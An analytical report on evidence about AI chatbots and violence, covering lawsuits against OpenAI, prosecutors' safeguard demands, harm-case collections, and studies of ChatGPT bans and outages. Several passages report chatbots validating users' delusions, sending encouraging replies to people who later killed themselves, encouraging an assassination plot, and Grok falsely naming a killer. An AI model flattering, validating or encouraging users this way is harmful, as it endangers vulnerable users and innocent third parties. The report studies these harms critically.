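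Florida's attorney general has similarly accused OpenAI of facilitating a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and wants a law imposing heavy fines on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reports that a woman injured in the shooting sued OpenAI in October 2026.

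### Lawsuits and the prosecutors' letters

The Tumbler Ridge litigation has grown to at least 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed several of these in California on 2 September 2026, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by telling the police what it knew (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

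OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases in September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The motions were apparently still pending in early December. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a request by OpenAI and Altman to keep the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, apart from narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons. Her ruling concerned public access to court documents, not whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

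*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes broader suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October. The attorneys general coordinated, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages in their complaints, so these are not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

Also on 3 December, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies on behalf of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence. They called the use of chatbots to facilitate shootings a "growing threat" and made five demands:

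- Chatbots should withhold information that could facilitate gun violence.
- If a user shows interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a crisis mode that the user can't undo by calling the conversation role play.
- People should review high-risk conversations about firearms.
- Companies should refer serious threats to police or mental health teams.
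- Companies should publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them.

The Associated Press asked the companies for comment, but neither AsiaOne's version of its report nor ABC News' version, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), includes a reply. OpenAI prohibits using its services for violence or self-harm, but the prosecutors object that its policy on weapons is vague and that the company has no mandatory rule for alerting police.

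The letters cite three cases. In two of them, a 14-year-old boy in Florida and a 23-year-old man in Texas killed themselves after chatbots had sent them encouraging replies. Only the third case, Tumbler Ridge, involved violence against other people.

### How researchers and the press collect cases

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful collection of reports. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project, a support group, invited people to report mental health harms through a form on its website. After removing duplicates and unusable answers, the researchers had 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Pairs of clinicians then coded each account.

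Delusions appeared in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide and five described harm to others. The count of five is uncertain because the two raters initially disagreed about harm to others in roughly 12 reports, and a third rater had to decide. The two raters agreed on 93.5% of reports, but almost no report mentioned violence, so raters who mostly answered "no" would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The form may also have missed some violence, because the version for relatives and friends listed arrest and death among the possible harms but not harm to other people.

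Morrin and colleagues describe their results as a preliminary safety signal and say that they can't show how common such harms are or whether chatbots caused them. The reports were retrospective and unverified, and came from people who wanted to report harm. Reported harms clustered between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made one of its models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. But more people were also using chatbots, and a survey that opened in August would collect many recent experiences.

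Public databases are less systematic. In early 2026 the website LLMDeathCount listed 23 deaths since March 2023, mostly suicides, and attributed 16 to ChatGPT, according to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A forum post by brianpeiris, *LLMDeathCount.com*, presents the site as a memorial that also calls out the companies responsible, so it isn't meant to be a sample. Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots* covers cases where someone has cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor, so an accusation can be enough for a case to be included.

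Adding such lists together would count some deaths twice. Even the OECD monitor alone repeats the Connecticut killing, which appears again alongside an unrelated teenager's suicide in *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025). The monitor carries a disclaimer that its information does not represent the OECD's official views.

In November 2026, Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* described the North Carolina case as the tenth homicide in less than two years that ChatGPT was accused of abetting. At least one of the ten was not a homicide, since the man survived and sued. This press tally covers only accusations against ChatGPT, and lawyers and reporters have good reasons to look for more of them.

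Researchers have also used cases to test chatbots. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 cases, three for each of six harms, including homicide. They chose harms for which documented cases were available and set the number of cases per harm themselves, so the collection does not show how common each harm is. From these cases they generated 2,160 fictional scenarios and tested four models on them. Another AI model judged that 37% of the replies made further harm more likely. This figure measures how chatbots respond to simulated users in crisis and includes no data on real people's behaviour.

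Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that AI interactions "demonstrably contributed" to the outcomes in their 18 cases, which is a strong claim to base on published accounts. Case summaries can easily omit contrary evidence. For example, they describe the Windsor chatbot as having actively encouraged the assassination plot but leave out the replies that discouraged Chail.

### Fifty thousand homicides without any effect

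These counts cannot show how much violence chatbots cause, because they include only people who used a chatbot and suffered or caused harm, with no comparison group. They also cannot include attacks that a chatbot talked someone out of.

The number of users is now so large that many killers will have used a chatbot by coincidence. The world homicide rate is about 5 per 100,000 people a year. If a billion people use chatbots and kill at that rate, then:

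1,000,000,000 × 5 / 100,000 = 50,000 homicides a year

All 50,000 homicides would be "linked" to a chatbot because the killer had used one, even if chatbots had no effect. Recent use is hardly better evidence. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million people using ChatGPT each week. At the same homicide rate, about 870 homicides a week would be committed by someone who had used it in the previous seven days.

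This calculation is crude. The homicide rate counts victims, not offenders, and the two differ when one person kills several people or a group kills one. Chatbot users are also unrepresentative of the world population, and many of the most violent places have relatively few of them. If users killed at a fifth of the world rate, the total would be 10,000 a year, still far more than the number of cases in any collection.

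A more serious objection is that, in the cases in the news, the killer had discussed the victim, the plan or the delusion with the chatbot. Such conversations are much rarer than ordinary use, but they also occur by coincidence, since people talk to chatbots about whatever is on their minds. If 10,000 users a year committed a killing they had thought about beforehand, and one in 100 of them mentioned it to a chatbot, there would be 100 disturbing transcripts a year even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

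By the same arithmetic, nobody can conclude that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the homicide rate among a billion users by 1%, about 500 more people would die each year. Newspapers and courts might never link most of those deaths to a chatbot, because nobody had looked at the killer's conversations. Ten accusations in two years are consistent with chatbots having no effect, causing hundreds of extra deaths, or reducing homicide. The number of accusations will also tend to rise as more people use chatbots and more police forces search chat logs, even if the risk per user stays the same.

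### What a transcript can show

A chat log records what the user asked, what the system replied and when. The older studies lacked such records. Yanagizawa-Drott knew which Rwandan villages could receive RTLM, but not who was listening or what they thought of it.

The order of events can rule out some explanations without a statistical study. Chail bought his weapon 23 days before he joined Replika, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. It may still have affected his timing, because it reassured him when he asked about going earlier. In other cases, investigators could use chat logs to determine whether a paranoid idea first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's replies, and whether the chatbot refused a request for help or met it.

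Reading chat logs also helps to distinguish the ways a chatbot might contribute to violence, which a study of outages can't do. Someone reading the Tumbler Ridge logs may be able to tell whether ChatGPT argued for violence, agreed with a grievance or answered technical questions. A developer needs that information to decide which kind of reply to change, even if nobody knows how many attacks the change would prevent.

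A transcript can't show what the user would have done without the conversation. Users can lie, write fiction or test the system, which is part of why OpenAI's employees disagreed about the messages in June 2025. Other influences, such as a quarrel at home, may not appear in the log. A reply that looks decisive after a killing may be one that thousands of other users received without becoming violent.

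A sample of conversations with similar users who harmed nobody would make the logs much more informative. If a certain kind of validation were equally common in both groups, finding it in a killer's transcript would be little evidence that it contributed to the violence. Researchers could also run case-crossover studies, which compare a person's chatbot use just before a violent act with the same person's use at other times. Another option is to link usage records to police records.

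### Causation in court and in a population

A court can hold a company responsible for one death without knowing whether its product makes violence more or less common. Suppose a chatbot helps one man commit a murder and talks ten others out of committing one. Overall, it has reduced the number of murders by nine, but the victim's family may still have a good case. Similarly, the Rwanda tribunal did not need an estimate of RTLM's overall effect to convict one of the station's founders.

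Chatbots might also cause many deaths without the overall numbers proving that they caused any particular one. Suppose chatbots raised the annual rate of homicides committed by a billion users from 5 to 6 per 100,000. They would then cause 10,000 of the 60,000 killings by users each year, or one in six. American civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, so a one-in-six chance would not be enough. A family would need evidence about its own case, such as a transcript, to show that a chatbot probably caused the death.

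The Tumbler Ridge claims about a failure to warn depend on what would have happened if OpenAI had called the police in June 2025, rather than if Van Rootselaar had never used ChatGPT. Even if the chatbot had no influence on her, OpenAI could have learned something from her use of it that might have saved lives. But the police already knew her. According to the newspaper reports relayed by PERF, they had visited her home many times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from the house and later returned them.

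## Outages, bans and other natural experiments on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

A chat log can't show what its user would have done without the chatbot. An outage or a ban can help show this, because it takes the chatbot away from many people at once, whatever they were planning to do with it. Researchers have used such events to study programming, share trading and web searches. None of these studies measured violence, hate crime or self-harm, but they show how much bans and outages interrupt people's use of AI, which matters for studying violence the same way.

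### Italy's ban and its programmers

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data. The service returned at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The ban was unrelated to anything programmers had done, and neighbouring countries kept their access. This let researchers compare the change in Italian programmers' work with the change elsewhere, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

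Within three weeks of Italy's ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of software) by users who listed an employer or other organization. The paper made eight comparisons for those two days, using four measures of activity in two groups of users. Only this one was significant, so the result could easily be due to chance.

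The same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), in which the main result disappeared. Italian users were about as likely as before to do productive work on a given day, although they resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were more active, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Only the increase in accepted changes clearly survived a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

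Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months and found almost the reverse.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time covered after the ban began | About a week | Four working days | Eight weeks, half of them after the ban |
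| Main outcome | Any software release that day | Any productive action that day | Number of new projects and code contributions |
| Overall effect of the ban | About −50% for two days | Not significant | −6.4% |
| Effect on less experienced users | No clear difference | About +8% | −15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture the effect on software projects. But they also report that their estimates hardly change when they use only the first week of the ban, so the length of the study alone does not explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval in the 2024 paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky runs from about −4% to +9%, which excludes a fall of 6.4%. The papers do measure different outcomes, though, with one recording whether people worked at all on a given day and the other how much they did. They also define inexperienced users differently, one as those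 who joined GitHub since 2017 and the other as the newest quarter of users.

After Italy's ChatGPT ban ended, Italians reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6% more than they had before it began. Regained access alone doesn't easily explain the increase, because they could also use ChatGPT before the ban. Publicity about the ban may have brought ChatGPT new users, or something else may have changed in Italy that spring.

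With only one country treated, such a change is difficult to rule out. Both teams calculated their standard errors as if each programmer were a separate piece of evidence, though all the Italians went through the same ban in the same weeks. Adding more programmers would not separate the ban's effect from the effects of other events in Italy. A study of the ban's effect on assaults would have the same problem and far fewer events to count.

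Even a sound estimate would not show why output changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave novices wrong answers that they failed to notice, which would be an effect of the replies' content. They acknowledge that it may instead have distracted novices, which would be time displacement.

### Getting round a ban

Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used trends in other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened without the ban. On the first working day after it began, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point index of search interest. Over the week, the number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9% higher than expected.

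The economists had no daily figures on VPN use, and people who searched for a VPN may not have used one. The jump in searches still casts doubt on the assumption in *Beyond Code* that few people had adopted VPNs in the first week. The two teams also disagree about which rival chatbots Italians could use. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European release to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024.

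The second team also tested whether programmers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not affect. If they had, work should have fallen less in programming languages that Copilot supports. It did fall less, by 5.2% compared with 8.5% in other languages, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Neither team observed who used ChatGPT before or during the ban, so both estimated the effect of the ban (the reduced form) but not how much it reduced ChatGPT use (the first stage), as in the study of Rwandan radio. If 30% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and the ban stopped all of them, a 6.4% fall in total output would mean that each lost about 21% of their output. If half of them got round the ban, the same fall would mean a loss of about 43% for each person cut off, and the data are compatible with either figure.

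People also get around longer restrictions. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and early users needed a phone number and an internet address from a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the abstracts of scientific papers posted online before journal publication. They had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the original and polished versions apart by their wording, such as frequent use of "delve".

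In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, its estimated use was not significantly lower where it was prohibited. By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of papers from China and 11% of papers from countries with legal access. China's first major legal chatbot opened to the general public only at the end of that month. Online sellers had begun supplying approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers to people without access.

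This is a comparison between countries, not a natural experiment. Chinese scientists have more reason than British ones to want help with English, and their use might have been even higher without the restrictions. To address the language difference, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use where ChatGPT was prohibited. The classifier also wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of papers from before ChatGPT existed, but at similar rates in both groups of countries.

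Scientists are probably better than most people at getting around a block, and more motivated to try. A casual user may give up when the site fails to load, while someone who depends on a chatbot pays for a VPN. The compliers in a study of a ban, meaning the people who stop using the chatbot because of it, would then be mostly casual users, and the study could easily leave out someone who used a chatbot as heavily as Jaswant Singh Chail.

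### Outages and share trading

An outage gives users less time to find a way around it than a ban does. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading declined significantly when ChatGPT was down, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT*. The decline was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, as one would expect if investors use ChatGPT to interpret news.

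A later study by Xiaoxue He, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), focuses on individuals who trade for themselves. It covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. The outages lasted from 16 to 390 minutes, averaging about 101. For each company, the study compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. For example, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 p.m. on 20 March 2023 and was still down when the market closed at 4 p.m., so the study compares that period with the same hours on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March. It leaves out 15 March because there was another outage that day.

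Matching by clock time controls for lasting differences between companies and for the daily rhythm of trading, which is busiest near the opening and the close. The comparison is still valid only if, without the outage, that day would have resembled the days before it.

During outages, individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades fell by 6.3%. People's behaviour can therefore change during an interruption of an hour or two. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded. A placebo test that moved each outage to the previous day found no significant effect, but this is only moderately reassuring because the t-statistics were −1.34 and −1.64, compared with −2.30 and −2.40 for the real outages. Trading may already have been somewhat low the day before. The study's 1.56 million observations also come from only 21 outages.

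Xiaoxue He identified the causes of 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and a power failure at a data centre, and none had a plausible link to the stock market. The causes of the other ten are unknown. If unusually heavy use of ChatGPT caused some of them, they may have coincided with events that also affected trading. This problem would be worse in a study of violence, because alarming news could both overload a chatbot and provoke attacks.

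An outage may also affect some users more than others. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 91-minute disruption on 19 February 2025, when a misconfigured internal experiment set off a surge in traffic. Engineers stabilized the system by cutting off free users, and service for paying customers then gradually recovered. A researcher who assumed that everyone lost access for 91 minutes would have misestimated the first stage, the outage's effect on access. The cause was at least unrelated to the news.

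Both trading studies found that share prices moved less during ChatGPT outages, but they explain this differently. Cheng, Lin and Zhao take it as a sign that investors were trading on less information, and conclude that ChatGPT makes share prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT leads many investors to overreact in the same way by giving them similar advice. In support of this, share prices within an industry moved together less when ChatGPT was down. The strongest common pattern accounted for 14.1% of the variation in returns during outages and 20.8% at the matched times.

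If that is right, a chatbot can coordinate people who have never been in contact, without the shared broadcast or network that earlier audiences needed. But neither team could see what investors asked or what ChatGPT replied. The Italian evidence is also inconclusive. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues in which the ban made Italian investors' holdings more correlated, not less, though this is a different measure from the movement of prices across a market.

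Household browsing records can supply the first stage that these studies lack. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examines OpenAI's decision in February 2025 to open ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. People often start using a chatbot because their needs have changed, and those needs can also affect their other behaviour. Here, households that already used ChatGPT anonymously gained the feature on a date they had not chosen. The study tests whether the feature increased their use of ChatGPT and whether it replaced ordinary web searches.

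### Before and after a single date

Some studies have outcomes closer to harm but weaker comparisons. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, compared reports of online abuse before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They estimated:

Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·D + β3·P + ε

Y is the number of reports in a week, and T is the number of weeks since the start of the data. D is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, and P is the number of weeks since the release. β0 is the starting level, and β1 is the trend before the release. β2 is the jump at the release, β3 is the change in the trend afterwards, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

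Reports to a database of suspicious internet addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week, from about 4.6 million just before. Reports to a database of cryptocurrency scams jumped by 722 a week, from about 950. Both jumps are statistically significant, and the second remained so after the researchers controlled for the price of Bitcoin.

This shows that reports rose around the end of November 2022, but not that ChatGPT caused the rise. There is no comparison group, because ChatGPT, unlike American television, became available almost everywhere on the same day. Anything else that happened around that date could also explain the rise. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that month, for example, which could have led to more scams and more people reporting them. The databases may also have gained new contributors.

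The shape of the increase is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused it. Reports of suspicious addresses jumped at once and then showed no further significant rise. If criminals' use of ChatGPT were the cause, a climb over several months would be more likely, because they would have needed time to discover it and work out how to use it. Luu and Samuel say that causality "must be interpreted with caution" and note that a control series would strengthen the method.

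The date when AI use begins can also differ between organizations. DC Weekly was a Russian-backed website that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, it copied stories almost word for word from other sites. From that day, its articles had new wording, and one included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

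After adopting AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. The researchers chose that period for comparison because output had dropped in the two months before the site adopted AI, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey experiment with 880 American adults in which the newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

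The site's operators chose when to adopt AI, so the timing wasn't random. They may also have hired staff or received more money at the same time, which Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out. The study measures how much propaganda the site produced, not how many people read it or what they did afterwards.

### Short outages and quick substitutes

Xiaoxue He regards the estimated effects on trading as lower limits for the effect of AI in general, because a person who loses ChatGPT can open another chatbot in seconds. But ChatGPT accounted for 77% of visits to the 60 largest generative AI tools in April 2025, so its outages still removed the tool most people used. As more people get used to using several chatbots, researchers will learn less from one company's outage about how people would behave without any chatbot.

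The simultaneous disruption of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 is more useful than an outage of one service in that users could not simply switch among the three, though they could still use other companies' chatbots or models on their own computers. To use the event, a researcher would need to know how long each service was down, for which users, and why. If a fault in shared infrastructure caused the disruption, other websites and apps may have failed too. The exclusion restriction would then be doubtful, as it was for the local internet outages in the German Facebook study.

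Even a complete outage would usually be too short to measure an effect on violence. The 21 outages in the trading study lasted 2,120 minutes in total, or about 35 hours. At the world homicide rate, a billion chatbot users would commit about 200 homicides in that time, and chance would typically move this number up or down by about 14. If chatbots caused 1% of those homicides and the outages prevented every one that chatbots would have caused, there would be two fewer deaths, far too few to detect. The trading study could detect a 5.6% fall in trading during the same outages because millions of shares change hands in an hour.

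Outages could at best reveal quick effects, such as those of encouragement or instructions during a crisis, and would miss slower harms, such as a delusion built up over months of conversation. Someone who wants encouragement or instructions may also come back two hours later, so researchers would have to check for a rebound in violence over the following days, as Dahl and DellaVigna did after violent films.

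## Which assumptions fail when every user gets different content

The studies of bans and outages treated ChatGPT as a single thing that was either on or off, although it wrote something different for each user. People also use generative AI to make images, articles and posts that thousands of others see. The older research designs largely carry over to this public content because everyone who sees a given item sees the same thing, but private conversations violate several of the designs' assumptions.

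### AI content that many people see

A researcher can save a fake image, date it and count its views, so the methods used to study Facebook, VKontakte and Twitter still work when AI has made some of the posts. An outage interrupts both AI-made and human-made posts, and a law against hateful posts applies to both. The old difficulties also remain, such as feeds that differ between users.

Choosing the right comparison is the new difficulty, because without AI people would have written or faked something else. The effect of a campaign that uses AI is the amount of violence with the campaign minus the amount there would have been without it. The effect of AI is only the amount of violence with the campaign minus the amount there would have been if people had made the material by hand. If there would be 50 assaults with AI-made posters, 48 with hand-made ones and 10 with no campaign, the campaign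 caused 40 assaults and AI caused 2. An outage that stopped the campaign could at best show the campaign's effect of 40 assaults, not the 2 caused by AI.

The Russian-backed site DC Weekly shows how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution to propaganda. Its articles were about as persuasive after it adopted AI as before, so any added influence would have to come from publishing more articles or choosing them better. Wack and colleagues think the news it rewrote with AI probably served mainly to make the site look genuine, so that readers would believe its invented stories about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one such story, about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. The operators also had AI score other outlets' articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. Counting the readers of AI-written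 pages would miss AI's role in making the invented stories believable and in selecting articles.

Without AI, networks of fake accounts often copy and paste their messages. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, which post one hand-written message repeatedly because repetition makes a claim seem truer. AI can reword the message each time, so its effect is whatever the rewording adds. AI could matter more for work that nobody would do by hand. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) relays evidence that a system for tailoring false stories to particular audiences can cost as little as $400, and that a simple script could produce 1,000 versions of a false message and improve them using data on how people respond.

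Researchers also need to know which content AI made. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 articles by the fact-checking charity Full Fact about content that might have involved AI. The fact-checkers were certain of AI's involvement in only 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 46 of the 112 items could contribute to serious harm, including riots and vigilante violence. They judged that the other 66 had little or no such potential, most often because too few people believed them. The study did not measure how much harm the items caused.

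### The riots in England in summer 2024

On 29 July 2024 a British 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, a town in north-west England. Within hours, social media posts claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but a riot broke out in Southport that evening. *Understanding the 2024 Summer Riots in the UK* (Drury, Ball and colleagues, 2026) counts about 29 outbreaks of disorder in 27 towns and cities over seven days. Crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers, and more than 300 police officers were injured.

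AI's part in spreading the false name is uncertain. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) says the name came from Channel3Now, a website set up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. But *Inside the far right disinformation networks that fuelled the UK riots* (Hyphen, 2024) reports that an X user had posted the name earlier that day, and she says she was not the first to share it. Logically Facts (2024) puts the website's article at 16:50 UTC (5:50 p.m. in Britain) and notes that it mixed the false name with genuine police statements. One analyst took this as a sign that AI had assembled the article, but a careless person could have produced the same text.

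The article may still have helped the name spread by making it look like news. By 3 p.m. the next day, more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the name over 30,000 times, according to ISD's *From rumours to riots*. The name was already circulating when the article appeared, and X's software promoted it as a trending topic, so nobody can tell how many of those mentions depended on the website.

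Total audience figures are a poor first stage. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reports 155 million impressions on X for false or unfounded claims about the attacker, but an impression records only that a post was displayed, and one person can account for many impressions. The committee also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the false name, many times the population of Britain. That figure adds up the followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared, whether or not they saw it.

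AI-made material did circulate during the riots. Stockwell describes songs that called on people to "hunt down" groups associated with the killer. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, covers three Facebook posts:

| Post | Shared | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Text calling for people to smash mosques and burn buildings where migrants live | 31 July | Over 1,000 |
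| Likely AI image of Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler | 31 July | Over 1,000 |
| Likely AI image of a giant white man chasing Muslim men, with a time and place to gather | 4 August | Under 1,000 |

LSE's short video *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025) makes a much stronger claim than this evidence supports. Both image posts appeared after the first riot. They were reposts, so the originals may be older and may have reached far more people, but the Board's ruling doesn't establish either. The image of the giant man advertised a gathering in Newcastle on 10 August, after the riots had ended. If that gathering had gone ahead and turned violent, the time and place, which anyone can write without AI, might have mattered more than the picture.

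Hostility to asylum seekers had been growing for years. The University of Liverpool notes that there were 253 protests outside hotels in 2022, twice as many as in 2021, and that another, in Knowsley in early 2023, became a riot. Drury and colleagues add that far-right activists promoted the 2024 events locally, and that the violence continued after the claims about the killer were shown to be false. This suggests that something besides the false name also helped keep the riots going, though some rioters may never have seen or believed the correction.

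Official inquiries differ in emphasis. The parliamentary committee concluded that online activity played "a key part" in driving the violence. HMICFRS's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, a summary of the police inspectorate's findings, calls the causes complex and says online content "further fuelled" the spread. Neither inquiry had a comparison that could separate the effect of the posts from that of the murders.

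The false claims were available throughout the country, so they can't by themselves explain why Tamworth rioted while many equally deprived towns did not. Local conditions might explain that difference, but not why so many places rioted in the same week. Researchers could test whether the claims and local conditions worked together, as Müller and Schwarz did in Germany, by checking whether violence rose more where more people had seen the claims. Stockwell mentions a monitoring tool that located British hotspots for the false stories. But people in hotspots may have shared the stories because they were already hostile to migrants, and one riot seems to have made others more likely, which would make any comparison between towns less reliable.

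Even a convincing study of this kind would estimate the effect of all the false claims together. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need places where people saw the same rumours and calls to gather but not the AI-made songs, images and articles, and no such places are known. Data is also lacking more generally. Computer Weekly quotes a 2026 international AI safety report's finding that malicious use, including influence and manipulation, "remains difficult to assess".

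### When the chatbot talks to one person

Chatbots can also bring public rumours into private conversations. Stockwell explains that chatbots search the internet when asked about breaking news and may repeat false posts in a confident, personal answer. After the murder of Charlie Kirk in 2025, X's chatbot Grok wrongly identified an innocent person as the killer. If someone had attacked that person, researchers would have had to find out whether the attacker got the name from Grok or from the posts it drew on.

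The older designs rest on five assumptions, which hold to different degrees for public and private content:

| Assumption | Public AI content | Private conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The content is known and shared | Yes, for any one post | No |
| Exposure comes by accident | Sometimes | Rarely, because users start the conversation |
| Exposure varies between places | To some extent | Often not, because releases are national or global |
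| Access affects violence only through persuasion | Doubtful, because posts also help people organize | No, because chatbots also give practical help and take up time |
| The treatment stays the same | Yes, for a saved post | No, because models change often |

#### Known and shared content

Everyone listening to RTLM at the same moment heard the same words, and Straus could read transcripts of some of its broadcasts. A chatbot's words depend partly on what the user types, so researchers can't use a particular message as the cause they study. They have to study the effect of something the user's typing doesn't change, such as access to the chatbot or the version of the model behind it.

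In their petition experiments, Hackenburg's team randomly assigned people to a model. This gives a valid estimate of the effect of that assignment, even though each conversation was different.

Comparing users by what the chatbot told them is much less reliable. Suppose users whose chatbot agreed with a paranoid belief later commit more violence than users whose chatbot disagreed. The more deluded users may have pressed harder until it agreed. Researchers could control for what each user wrote before the chatbot's first reply, but controlling for later messages would remove part of the effect they are trying to measure, because the chatbot's replies influenced those messages.

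#### Accidental exposure

Chatbot users decide when to talk and what about, so their exposure isn't determined by something outside their control, as it is when a hill blocks a village's radio signal. Someone who already intends to attack may open the chatbot for that reason, and this alone can produce a large correlation between chatbot use and violence.

In a hypothetical population of a million users, 100 are planning an attack, and 10 of them will carry it out whatever the chatbot writes. Half of the planners discuss violence with the chatbot, including 5 of the 10 attackers. One in 1,000 of the other users also discusses violence with it, out of curiosity or to write a story. In total, about 1,050 users discuss violence, and 5 of them attack. Of the roughly 999,000 who don't, 5 also attack. The attack rate is about 950 times higher among users who discuss violence, although the chatbot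 has no effect on anyone.

Comparing each person with themselves at other times controls for lasting traits such as low self-control, but not for changes in intent. A man may talk to a chatbot more in the week before an attack because he is already preparing for it. It is safer to compare people with and without access to a chatbot, provided that their own choices did not determine who had access.

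#### Local variation

American television reached some cities years before others, so researchers could compare cities that had it with cities that didn't. But a company can release a new model to a whole country, or most of the world, on one day. Researchers can then only compare violence before and after the release, which has the same weakness as the study of online abuse around ChatGPT's release.

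Suppose a country has 10,000 homicides a year, the total usually changes by about 500 from year to year, and a new chatbot adds 5%. The extra 500 deaths would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If only half the country had received the chatbot at first, the ordinary change would affect both halves about equally and cancel out when they were compared. The half with the chatbot would then have about 250 more homicides than the other, and chance would typically change that difference by only about 100.

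Differences in how quickly people adopt a chatbot are a weaker substitute, because places with many early users may be richer, younger or better educated, and violence there may follow a different trend for those reasons. The same objection applied to Centerwall's comparison of American households that bought televisions early and late. A company can create variation that isn't geographical by giving different users different versions of a model on the same day.

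#### Persuasion as the only route

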